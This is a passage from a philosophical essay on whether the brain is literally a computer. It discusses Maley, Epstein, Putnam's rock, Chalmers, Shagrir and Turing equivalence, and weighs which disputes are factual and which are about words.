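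The philosopher Corey Maley does not require a computer to be programmable or universal. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he argues that we cannot use the theory of computation to determine which physical objects compute, just as we cannot use number theory to determine how many clouds are in a photograph, because someone first has to decide what counts as one cloud. He bases his own criterion on the devices that people have used for computing, including slide rules. Under this criterion, a thing computes if it contains representations and a mechanism changes them by responding to and altering only the physical property that does the representing.

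Maley distinguishes digital machines, which represent the digits of a number, from analog machines, which represent its size by the size of something else. A digital circuit might represent 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0, while an analog circuit might represent it as 86 volts. Changing the digital circuit's voltages in the right way is computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not.

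Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt by echolocation. The louder the bat's calls, the faster certain cells in the moth's ear fire. At low firing rates the moth turns away from the sound, and at high rates it flies erratically or folds its wings. Maley takes the firing rate to represent the loudness of the calls, and therefore roughly how close the bat is. Since one magnitude stands for another, this would be analog computation, even though each nerve pulse is all-or-nothing.

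Maley presents this as a claim that could turn out to be false. An experimenter could raise the firing rate directly, without playing any sound, and see whether the moth takes evasive action. Changing the shape of the pulses but not their rate should make no difference. If it did, the mechanism would be responding to something other than the firing rate, which Maley thinks does the representing.

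The weak point of Maley's criterion for computation is the term "representation", because, as he admits, researchers disagree about what a representation is. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and opens a switch. The bend varies with the temperature and the switch responds only to the bend, so the thermostat computes if the bend represents the temperature. Maley excludes light switches and lifts because, he says, they do not manipulate representations. He relies on near-agreement among cognitive scientists that brains contain representations, but Brette doubts that neural activity is a code in the required sense. Without a test for representation, Maley's criterion turns much of the argument about "computation" into an argument about "representation".

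### Does the brain store anything?

The psychologist Robert Epstein rejects nearly all of this vocabulary. He argued in *The empty brain*, a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, that people do not store memories, retrieve words or process information. He asked an intern to draw a dollar bill from memory, and then again with a real bill in front of her. The first drawing was far worse, although she had seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein concluded that her brain contains no stored representation of a dollar bill.

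The drawing does show that she couldn't call up a detailed picture, but the biologist PZ Myers replied in *What is a “computer”?* that a representation does not have to be a photograph. When he changed money in Seoul, he recognised the unfamiliar notes as money at once from their feel, their shape and the fine printing. His knowledge of money seems to be a set of associations, which help him recognise it but are not much use for drawing it.

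In *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit notes that he can draw a rough dollar bill but not a crystal of the mineral fletcherite, which he has never seen. Seeing the bill must have changed something in his brain, and he thinks it is reasonable to say that this change stores the bill. Epstein accepts that the intern's brain changed in a way that let her visualise the bill. So they agree that experience leaves a lasting change that later makes the drawing possible, but disagree about whether to call it storage. Epstein seems to want "store" to mean keeping a copy in a definite place. Shallit points out that artificial neural networks also spread what they have learned over many connections.

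The word "information" causes similar trouble. In Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016), the complexity researcher David Krakauer complains that Epstein confuses its everyday and technical meanings. In the technical sense, information is a reduction in uncertainty. If a sound could have come from any of eight equally likely directions and hearing it narrows them to two, the listener's uncertainty has fallen from three bits to one. Brains clearly process information in this sense, and Krakauer says information theory has helped engineers build cochlear implants. But a thermometer also reduces uncertainty, so processing information in this sense does not show that brains run algorithms or programs.

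Epstein's best example is a baseball player catching a high ball. In one account, the player estimates the ball's speed and angle, works out its path and runs to where it will land. Epstein prefers a 1995 account by the psychologist Michael McBeath and his colleagues, in which the player simply moves so that the ball keeps following a straight line against the background. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". Shallit replies that the rule is itself an elegant algorithm.

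A programmer could write the rule as an algorithm: look at the ball, measure how far it has drifted from the line, adjust speed and direction, and repeat. But the player might instead adjust continuously, as the Differential Analyser did, and Brette notes that feedback control is not in general algorithmic. Experimenters can test the more interesting difference between the two accounts without deciding whether the rule is an algorithm. A player who has worked out the landing point could run straight there, and might still arrive if the ball disappeared from view halfway, but a player who is keeping the ball on a line needs to keep seeing it.

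Shallit goes too far in the other direction when he says that whatever stores and processes information is called a computer. A lift stores which buttons people have pressed and uses that information to determine where to stop next, but hardly anyone calls it a computer for that reason.

### Which disagreements are about words?

Richards and Lillicrap are right that much of the dispute comes from definitions, but more than two are in use. Under all the definitions above, a laptop is a computer, but they give the same answer in few other cases. *What Is a Computer?* (Rapaport, 2018) surveys definitions from reference books, computer scientists and philosophers.

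| A computer is… | Slide rule | Literate adult with pencil and paper | Cat's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| machinery that can in theory compute every computable function (Richards and Lillicrap) | no | yes | yes, if real neurons can match the idealised ones |
| a man-made device that works step by step (everyday use) | no | no | no |
| something programmable (Brette) | no | yes in 2022, no in 2026 | no |
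| a mechanism that manipulates representations (Maley) | yes | yes | yes, if it contains representations |

The slide rule column is entirely about words, because everyone knows how a slide rule works. The argument that no organ can be a computer because nobody made it is also about words. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, describes a machine as an artefact that someone made for a purpose, and brains are obviously not machines in that sense. Shallit mocks this sort of reasoning with an imaginary Victorian who insists that a flying machine cannot fly because it has no feathers.

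Three of the cat's entries, however, depend at least partly on facts about brains. Researchers would have to find out how much the precision of real neurons limits what a circuit can remember, and whether any part of a brain holds instructions that another part carries out. Whether firing rates represent things is also partly a factual question, once someone has said what a representation would have to do. So is what kind of computing brains do, if any. Gary Marcus wrote in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (The New York Times, 2015) that we don't know whether brains are analog, digital or a mixture.

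Even a purely verbal disagreement can lead to bad arguments when someone argues under one definition and draws a conclusion that needs another. Epstein says that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others predict people will download their minds to computers because consciousness is like software. This prediction would not be supported by the brain being a computer in Richards and Lillicrap's sense, because their definition does not require software that can be separated from the tissue. Epstein concludes instead that downloading is impossible because brains are not computers, but this does not follow either. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the cells would not require the brain to contain any software, although it would leave open whether the result was the same person.

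## If any physical system can be described as computing, does the description say anything?

To claim that a listener's brain computes the direction a twig's sound came from, a researcher has to decide which physical states stand for which values. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle concluded that if researchers could choose these freely, rocks and walls would compute too. Philosophers call these triviality arguments, because we learn nothing about brains in particular from a description that fits everything.

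### A wall that runs a word processor

Eliasmith's adder could run on water, and in principle people could build a computer from cats, mice and cheese. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) thinks this is a problem for the claim that the brain is a computer. Nobody could make a carburettor out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s and that follow one another in the right order. By that standard, Searle argues, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

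Searle also argues that a state counts as a 0 only if somebody treats it as one, so being a 0 is not a physical property like mass. He considers this the deeper point. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar, but he thinks no definition would remove the need for an observer.

### Putnam's argument, with a rock

Searle does not show how to find the pattern in the wall, but Putnam had published a method in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. It applies to finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning any object that its surroundings can affect, implements every automaton of the simplest kind, which has no inputs or outputs.

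Putnam's own example divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven stages, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter one. A rock lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. We want it to implement an automaton that alternates between the states 0 and 1. We work out on paper that the automaton goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, then define the rock's "state 0" as "T or T+2" and its "state 1" as "T+1 or T+3". Under these definitions, the rock alternates between the two states for as long as we watch, as the automaton's rule requires.

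The same four temperatures will serve for other machines:

| Temperature | Alternating machine | Machine that switches on and stays on | Two-digit binary counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| T+1 | 1 | 1 | 01 |
| T+2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| T+3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The method fails if the rock repeats a state. If the rock cooled back to T at the fourth step, T would have to stand for both 0 and 1 in the alternating machine. Putnam therefore used the rock's complete physical state instead of its temperature, and argued that this state never repeats because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep altering it.

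To fill in a column of labels, someone must first work out what the automaton does. The rock contributes only four different states in a row. For the same reason, nobody could use Searle's wall to write a letter. To find out which molecular movements stand for the next screen of text, they would first have to run WordStar on something else. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that relabelling a wall's states afterwards does not make the wall respond differently to different inputs.

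### States that did not occur

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched the rock to one run of the automaton, not to the automaton itself. An automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances, and Chalmers requires an implementation to get these right too. The rock does not, because if it were at T in the evening, it would cool to an unlabelled temperature. If the automaton had two further states, 2 and 3, which it never reached on this run, nothing in the rock would correspond to them.

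Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose we strap a watch and a dial to the rock. With the dial at 1, odd ticks stand for 0 and even ticks for 1; with the dial at 2, they stand for 2 and 3. The watch ticks whatever the conditions around it, and if someone had set the dial to 2, the rock would have gone through 2, 3, 2, 3. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, provided the watch never stops. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

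Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement automata that have inputs and outputs. But he argued that anything with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour, which would mean that claims about inner computation add nothing to claims about behaviour. Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels again cover only the inputs that happened to arrive. This time, adding a dial and a record of all past inputs repairs the argument. For example, take a device that answers 0 to every number. With the dial and the record attached, it implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 either way, a result Chalmers calls "quite counterintuitive".

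His solution is to divide the automaton's state into parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of the parts' values. The binary counter in the table shows how much difference these requirements make. Its right digit changes at every step, and its left digit changes only when the right digit is 1. The left half of the rock can hold the left digit, with T and T+1 standing for 0 and the two higher temperatures for 1. The right half can hold the right digit, with T and T+2 standing for 0 and the other two for 1. As the whole rock warms evenly, its halves represent 00, 01, 10 and 11 in turn.

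Suppose we shade the left half so that it is still at T when the right half reaches T+1. The rock's state now stands for 01, so the next state should stand for 10. But when we remove the shade, the halves warm to T+1 and T+2 (ignoring heat flow between them), which stands for 00. The left half warms at the same rate whatever the right half is doing, so nothing in the rock carries a digit. In a real counter, a connection between the two parts does this.

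A system could still meet Chalmers's conditions if every part kept a record of all the other parts, but a system with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers would like to exclude even these impossible systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. Every object also implements something, even if only a single-state automaton, and most implement several. He thinks this is harmless, because very few objects implement any given complicated automaton.

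Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that for a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states, or trace, of a program's run. Chalmers had already said that a videotape of his life might go through the same states as he does without being a cognitive system. A trace is a poor explanation, whatever it implies about minds, because it can't be used to predict any case except the one that has already happened.

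### How free should the choice of labels be?

Chalmers's requirement of separate regions may be too strict. As he notes, an ordinary computer can move an item of data around its memory. Artificial neural networks often spread one value over many units that also help carry other values. But he warns that without some such requirement, dividing states into parts would achieve nothing, and a 2025 result supports this warning.

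In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) let researchers translate a system's variables into new ones before matching them to an algorithm. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effects as making the corresponding change in the system. Their example is a task used with children and chimpanzees. The participant sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. A pair-by-pair algorithm checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and compares the two results.

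Another circuit might compare the shapes but compute the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it indicates whether the faces match. An observer can infer that from the shape result and the final answer, because the two agree exactly when the faces match. If we allow this translation, the circuit implements the pair-by-pair algorithm.

If any translation is allowed, Putnam's problem returns. Geiger and colleagues report a theorem by Sutter and others that any neural network implements any algorithm for the task it performs, if the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. These translations exist in principle, but Sutter's team found them very hard to construct. But for a real network trained on the matching task, a simple rotation was enough to reveal the pair-by-pair algorithm. A rotation replaces the activities of a group of units with fixed weighted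 sums of them.

Geiger and colleagues still count the contrived cases as implementations, but not as good explanations. If a child solves the task pair by pair and can also tell whether two arrows point the same way, she should manage a version with shapes and arrows. We would have no reason to expect this if we could find the algorithm in her brain only through a contrived translation. The choice of labels matters because only some labels let us predict new behaviour rather than redescribe what we have already seen.

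Other philosophers restrict the labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024 that all physical states with the same label must be equally informative about the rest of the computation. The rock fails this test because T and T+2 are both labelled 0, but anyone who knows that the rock is at T+2 also knows that this is the second 0. In a digital circuit that represents 1 by about five volts, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts should be equally informative.

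Most work from 2026 takes a similar view. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies that a thrown rock computes its path, because the rock has no physical structure for writing values in and reading them out. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that triviality arguments succeed against mere labelling, but not against systems whose parts respond to interventions as the computation requires. By contrast, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives Putnam's argument to show that we have no reason to think a system is conscious just because it can be interpreted as computing. That seems right, but the paper also holds that computation is never an intrinsic property of a physical system. The ease of labelling rocks is weak evidence for this, since a real counter passes tests that the rock fails.

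### What is the mechanism for, and what do its signals mean?

None of these restrictions fully answers Searle's point about observers. He compares computers to chair-shaped objects we might find in nature, which would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way. He adds that biologists have described the cells a frog uses to detect bugs entirely in terms of anatomy and physiology, and he thinks such an account makes a computational one irrelevant.

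Piccinini tries to define computation without appeal to an observer. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a set of organised parts whose function is to manipulate what he calls vehicles, such as voltages, beads or nerve pulses. *Does Computation Require Representation?* describes this manipulation as following a rule that responds to differences between portions of the vehicles. Piccinini denies that the vehicles have to represent anything. The rock in the sun does not compute, because it has no such function. A stomach does not compute either, because its function depends on the chemistry of food, whereas the rule for a counter works equally well with beads or voltages.

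Maley attacks the account on this last condition, medium independence, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. The difficulty is how abstract the rule has to be. If any process qualifies when described abstractly enough, a great many biological mechanisms will compute, and one of Piccinini's readers suggested that simple enzymes might. If the process must really be independent of its material, nerve cells may not qualify, because what a pulse does depends on the chemistry of the synapse it reaches.

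An example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir raises a harder problem. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, imagines a cell with two input channels. One delivers more than 50 millivolts when something brown is in view, and the other does so when a cow is in view. The cell emits more than 50 millivolts only if both inputs exceed 50. It emits less than 25 if both inputs are below 25, and between 25 and 50 in all other cases. We can count a signal as 1 if it is above 50 millivolts, or if it is above 25:

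| Inputs (millivolts) | Output (millivolts) | 1 means above 50 | 1 means above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | below 25 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 70 and 10 | 25 to 50 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 30 and 30 | 25 to 50 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 70 and 70 | above 50 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

With the line at 50 the cell computes AND, and with the line at 25 it computes OR. Both descriptions correctly predict the output for inputs the cell has not received, which the rock's description cannot do. Nothing in the cell's internal workings makes one description more correct than the other.

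Shagrir argues that what the signals mean determines which computation matters. Signals above 50 millivolts stand for brown things and cows, so the computation that matters is AND. It also explains why the output stands for brown cows, which the voltages alone do not. The AND operation mirrors a relation in the world, because brown cows are exactly the things in both the set of brown things and the set of cows. This is also an answer to Searle's frog example. Physiology can explain when a cell fires, but not why its firing carries information about one thing rather than another.

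In the same paper, Shagrir accepts that we can view anything as a computer, including stomachs and washing machines. We usually don't, because we want to know how they digest or wash, not how they get from one piece of information to another. Our interests determine whether we describe something as computing, but not whether the description is true. In his later book, *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir holds that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not compute, because they have no semantic properties. This gives a firmer boundary, but it relies even more on a theory of what gives a state its meaning.

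Piccinini objects that this is circular. Many philosophers hoped that computation would explain how brain states come to mean anything, and it cannot do so if we need the meanings to identify the computation. Shagrir accepts this and thinks the explanation of meaning will have to come from elsewhere, such as a state's causes or biological purpose. His account is consistent, but it is incomplete until someone supplies that explanation.

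An experimenter could make some progress on the brown-cow cell without settling this dispute. If the cells that receive its output respond only to signals above 50 millivolts, then the rest of the brain uses it as an AND gate, whatever the signals mean. To find out whether the signals are about brown cows, the experimenter would also have to show the animal some white cows and brown horses.

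## What does Turing equivalence prove about the brain, and what does it leave open?

Even when researchers agree on which physical states stand for which values, a computational description can leave out a great deal. Turing-equivalent systems compute the same functions, but they may do so in very different ways and at very different speeds. Many philosophers have nevertheless used Turing's results to argue that we can understand minds without knowing how brains are built.

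### From Turing machines to minds

In the 2002 paper that contains the adder, Eliasmith sets out a typical version of the argument in seven steps:

1. Anything with a mind is a cognitive system.
2. Every cognitive system is a computational system.
3. A Turing machine can completely describe any computational system.
4. So a Turing machine can completely describe any cognitive system.
5. The definition of a Turing machine leaves its material open.
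6. So we can define cognitive systems without mentioning their material.
7. So we can define systems with minds in the same way.

Philosophers call this conclusion multiple realizability. It means that neurons, silicon or something else could produce the same mind. It usually goes with functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The philosopher Ned Block thought multiple realizability so plausible that its critics had the burden of proof.

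Eliasmith objects that step 4 doesn't follow, because "computational system" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2 it means a physical thing that computes, such as a brain or a laptop. Step 3 is true only if the term means a set of computations, an abstract scheme for getting from inputs to outputs. A Turing machine completely describes the addition that a silicon adder performs, but not the adder's weight, temperature or speed.

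Eliasmith rejects the reply that the ambiguity is harmless, mainly because he thinks speed matters to the mind. The ambiguity would be harmless if the computations included everything about a brain that matters to its mind, just as we can ignore an adder's weight because it doesn't matter to its adding. But the claim that they do include everything is new and needs its own support.

### The same function at different speeds

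Two hypothetical systems, Athlon Alan and Intel Alan, can both work out whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. Athlon Alan takes less than a second and Intel Alan takes nearly ten minutes. They compute the same function, but if the object is a foe, Intel Alan may die before reaching an answer.

This is a good objection to anyone who describes a mind only by the functions it can compute. It is a weaker objection to multiple realizability, because a functionalist can add to the description that the system must tell friends from foes within a second. Neurons and silicon might both manage this, and water flowing through pipes might not. Physics would then rule out some materials but still leave more than one. Eliasmith ends by asking for limits on time and resources that a system must meet to count as cognitive, and a functionalist could accept them.

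Eliasmith's second objection uses the water and silicon versions of the adder. Suppose a researcher finds both and doesn't know what they are for. If she describes the molecules in one and the electrons in the other, she will get two enormous rule tables that don't match, and she may never find the four states the designers had in mind. A third machine, Nala, is built from a rule table chosen at random. It also has a vast number of possible descriptions, and Eliasmith thinks the water adder is as likely to match one of these as it is to match a description of the silicon adder. Turing equivalence would then be too hard to find in some cases and too easy in others.

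This is Putnam's rock problem again, and some of the same remedies work. The researcher can put new strings of 1s on each tape, or disturb one state and see what changes. The two adders would respond alike under one fixed set of labels, but Nala almost certainly would not respond as they do. But Eliasmith is right that Turing equivalence does not supply these tests.

He supports his point about speed with a result that he attributes to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, that two implementations are not usefully equivalent unless they are almost identical. This is a mistake. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Brette distinguishes it from the number of steps that a program takes. Kolmogorov's invariance theorem says that for any two suitable universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string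 *x*,

*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*.

The constant is the length of an emulator, a program that lets *U* run programs written for *V*. If the emulator is 10,000 bits long and *V* needs a million bits to produce *x*, then *U* needs at most 1,010,000 bits, or 1 per cent more. The constant can matter a lot for short strings, as Eliasmith says, but for long ones the theorem makes the two machines look more alike. The constant is also unrelated to running time, since even a two-line program can run for a century.

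### Checking a palindrome

A better example of Eliasmith's point is checking whether a word is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. A Turing machine with one tape can do this by storing the first letter in its internal state, erasing it from the tape, moving to the far end and comparing the last letter. If the letters match, it erases the last one too, moves back and repeats. For a word of *n* letters, the successive trips take about *n*, *n* − 1, *n* − 2 steps and so on, or about *n*²/2 in total.

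A machine with two tapes can copy the word onto the second tape, return one head to the start, and then move the heads in opposite directions, comparing as it goes. This takes about 3*n* steps.

| Letters in the word | Steps with one tape | Steps with two tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 3 million |

At a million steps a second, the last row comes to nearly six days for one tape and three seconds for two.

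According to *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (2022), Maass proved that a one-tape machine needs at least order *n*² steps for this task, whatever method it uses and even if it can make lucky guesses. For example, if the middle third of a word of *n* binary digits is all 0s, the machine has to compare the two outer thirds, and only its head can carry information between them. The head of a 16-state machine can carry at most four bits each time it crosses the middle, because four bits are enough to identify the state. Comparing *n*/3 digits can therefore take about *n*/12 crossings of each of the *n*/3 middle squares, or *n*²/36 steps. Writing notes on the middle squares doesn't help, because the head has to carry the notes across too.

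One-tape and two-tape machines are Turing-equivalent, and we can imagine building both from the same parts. Their difference in speed comes from how their memory is organised, which Turing equivalence leaves out.

Computer scientists often ignore gaps of this size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that if any device can compute a function in time *T*(*n*), a Turing machine can do it in time *T*(*n*)ᵏ for some fixed *k*. In the palindrome example, *k* is 2. The thesis is a claim about physics, and quantum computers may be a counterexample. But even if it is true, squaring the time can be disastrous for an animal. If a brain locates a snapping twig in 100 successive one-millisecond steps, it takes a tenth of a second. A system that needed 100² such steps would take ten seconds, and by then whatever stepped on the twig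 could have moved.

### A universal card game

Proofs of universality can be even less informative about speed. In the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering, players normally use creatures and spells to defeat each other, but *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) proves that a player with the right cards can turn the game into a universal Turing machine.

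Each square of the tape is a creature. Creatures in the game aren't next to one another in any defined order, so a creature's toughness (how much damage it can take) records its distance from the head. The creature under the head has toughness 2. A green creature with toughness 3 is one square to the left, a white one with toughness 3 is one square to the right, and toughness increases by one with each square further out. Eighteen kinds of creature stand for the machine's 18 symbols.

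To read a square, one player casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2, which kills only the creature under the head. Its death triggers another card. For example, when an Aetherborn creature dies, one card creates a white Sliver, which implements the rule "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". Further spells adjust the other creatures' toughness, which shifts the whole tape by one square.

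Every move is compulsory, so the players have no decisions to make. Churchill and colleagues arranged the cards so that the first player wins if and only if the Turing machine halts. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will halt, so no algorithm can determine who will win from every such position.

The machine is very slow. *A Programming Language Embedded in Magic* (Howe and Churchill, 2024) reports that an optimised calculation of 1 + 1 took 3,958,876,878 cycles, each with a turn for both players. At one cycle a second, this would take about 125 years. The result was hundreds of creatures, and someone had to count the ones called Myr to find the answer, 2. For 2 + 3, a straightforward translation of an adding machine needed a tape of more than 40 million symbols, and no simulation could establish how long the sum would take. Howe and Churchill then built a different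 universal machine in the same game, which can add two numbers with a single instruction and generally carries out one instruction per cycle.

Because the card game Magic: The Gathering is universal, there can be no general method for predicting certain games. But we can't infer from its universality which cards are good, how people usually play, or whether a sum takes one cycle or four billion. Similarly, if somebody proved that a piece of brain tissue would be universal with unlimited memory, we still wouldn't know what the tissue normally does.

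The standard Turing machine also receives its whole input at the start and gives its output at the end. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind…*, argue that this makes it a poor model for much of cognition. A listener who starts turning towards the twig changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other, so her movement affects what she hears next. Petters and Jung list seven features that matter to models of the mind, including such interaction, several processes running at once, and operating in real time. None of these lets a system compute functions that a Turing machine cannot. They compare Turing-equivalent systems to clay and concrete bricks, which may be interchangeable without making all houses equivalent.

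A Turing machine could simulate the listener, her surroundings and the interaction between them, but the simulated listener would not find out where a real twig snapped. Petters and Jung also accept that if a Turing machine cannot compute a function, no mechanism can. Turing did not prove this claim, though many people attribute it to him.

### What Turing did not prove

The philosopher Jack Copeland has collected misreadings of the Church–Turing thesis. An earlier version of his entry on the thesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "myth" the claim that Turing showed a universal machine could simulate any machine at all. Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing proved his universal machine could compute anything that a computer of any architecture can compute. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, given enough memory and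 time, could produce any systematic pattern of responses to its surroundings.

Turing proved only that the universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine. He also argued for the Church–Turing thesis, without proving it, but that thesis is about what a person can work out by rote. Neither claim is about machines in general or about brains.

Copeland uses an imaginary machine to show that the difference matters. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, it can take infinitely many steps in two moments. It could find out whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts. It would write 0 on a chosen square, imitate the other machine, and change the 0 to 1 if that machine halted. After two moments, the square would hold the answer. Such a machine may be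 impossible to build, but that would be because of physics, not because of anything Turing proved.

Allen Newell, whose programs helped to popularise computer theories of problem-solving, made a related mistake. He took the agreement between Turing's, Church's and later definitions of computability as evidence about the limits of every possible mechanism. But the definitions all concern what a person can calculate by rote, so their agreement is little evidence about what other mechanisms can do. Copeland calls Newell's inference the equivalence fallacy.

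Searle thought Church's thesis trivially implied that a digital computer could simulate the brain. Copeland replied that it is an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, even approximately. Exact simulation is a problem for any system whose quantities vary smoothly, because most of their possible values are numbers that no Turing machine can compute.

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, concludes that the Church–Turing thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain our mental capacities. He treats that view as an empirical hypothesis, which needs support from evidence about minds and brains. It is easy to mistake the thesis for such support. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini says he was astonished to find this mistake in an encyclopedia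 article he had written, which said that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes".

### Simulating a brain and running its algorithm

A better argument that a computer could simulate a brain relies on noise. Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, argues that because noise is everywhere in the brain, only a finite amount of information can pass from one brain state to another, or between the brain and the world. Each nerve impulse seems to carry about one to three bits. If the information is finite, a finite-state automaton, which needs no endless tape, is enough to describe everything the brain computes.

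This argument at least starts from facts about brains, but the description it leads to might be useless. A network of only 300 on-off units has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write out a rule table for that many states, let alone learn anything from reading it.

Suppose that a computer can simulate the brain to any accuracy we like. It still doesn't follow that the brain runs an algorithm, just as the planets don't run the algorithms that astronomers use to predict their positions. A simple equation for a nerve cell's membrane makes the difference clear. If *V* is the voltage and *E* its resting level, then after a disturbance

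d*V*/d*t* = (*E* − *V*)/τ,

where τ is a fixed time that depends on the membrane. The voltage slides smoothly back to *E*. If it starts 10 millivolts above *E*, it is 3.7 millivolts above after a time τ.

The simplest way for a computer to solve this is to calculate the slope, assume it stays the same for a short step, and repeat. With ten steps in the time τ, the computer gets 3.5 millivolts. With two steps it gets 2.5. If each step is 2τ long, the simulated voltage jumps between 10 millivolts above *E* and 10 below forever. The programmer chooses the step length, and nothing in the membrane corresponds to it. In part 30 of his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette makes the same point about models of whole networks. Many different algorithms can simulate the same model, but the model itself contains no steps.

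Brette extends the point to computable functions in part 34 of *What is computational neuroscience?*. When a sealed box of gas is heated, its pressure rises according to *P* = *nRT*/*V*, where *n* is the amount of gas, *R* a constant, *T* the temperature and *V* now the volume. A Turing machine can calculate this pressure to any accuracy, but the gas doesn't reach it by multiplying and dividing. Brette also compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Both respond to a push in ways that physics can describe, but the dominoes fall one after another, a bit like the steps of an algorithm, while the whole tent moves at once.

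To show that a brain is more like the dominoes, a researcher would have to find several operations in a row, because a single operation that turns stimulus into response only restates what the brain does. Neuroscientists often relate the average firing rate of one group of cells during one period to the rate of another group slightly later. Brette thinks this can work when signals pass in one direction, but is much harder when they loop, as they do in every known nervous system.

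However, loops and smooth changes don't rule out an algorithm. A laptop's voltages also change smoothly, and its circuits are full of loops. Engineers can still find the steps, because a clock signal determines when each part of the circuit takes in a new value. Anyone who claims that a brain runs an algorithm needs to find something in the brain that separates one step from the next, though it need not be a central clock.

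### Choosing between descriptions

If several kinds of description can all be true of the brain, we need some other way to choose between them. In 2010 Eliasmith compared four: computational, dynamical, statistical and control-theoretic. He argued that all four can describe brain function, and that a good description should also meet these criteria:

- it links measurements to the states in the description in a simple way, so that researchers can see how new data bear on it;
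- it helps them divide the system into parts;
- it accounts for variability, including noise;
- it identifies mechanisms specific enough for researchers to intervene in them and predict the results.

He also wanted one kind of description to cover everything from single cells to language.

| Kind of description | What it suits best | How Eliasmith judges it for brains |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | systems with clearly separate states, usually ones that engineers built | brain recordings don't divide naturally into such states, and noise usually drops out |
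| Dynamical, as some cognitive scientists use it | simple behaviour with few variables | its parameters are hard to connect to anything an experimenter can change |
| Statistical | complicated systems with unknown mechanisms | it predicts behaviour without saying what produces it |
| Control-theoretic | systems in which one part steers another | it does best on all the criteria |

His example of a statistical description concerns driving in fog. People tend to drive faster in fog because low contrast makes motion look slower. Stocker and Simoncelli worked out each volunteer's expectations about speed from their answers in an experiment, then used those expectations to predict their judgements in many other tests. The predictions were good, but they gave little idea of how the brain makes the judgements.

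Control theory divides a system into a controller and a "plant", which is whatever the controller steers. The steam-engine governor, which keeps an engine at a steady speed, is a well-known example. In the body, the nerves that direct movement are the controller, the muscles and limbs are the plant, and the senses report what the plant is doing. We could describe the listener in this way. If her head is at angle *x* and the twig is at angle θ, a simple controller turns the head at a speed proportional to the remaining angle:

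d*x*/d*t* = *k*(θ − *x*).

This description predicts the effects of interventions. Halving *k* should make the turn take twice as long, but the listener should still end up facing the twig. If someone gently pushes her head off course, she should correct for it. She does not need to follow a list of steps, although a computer could simulate her by following one.

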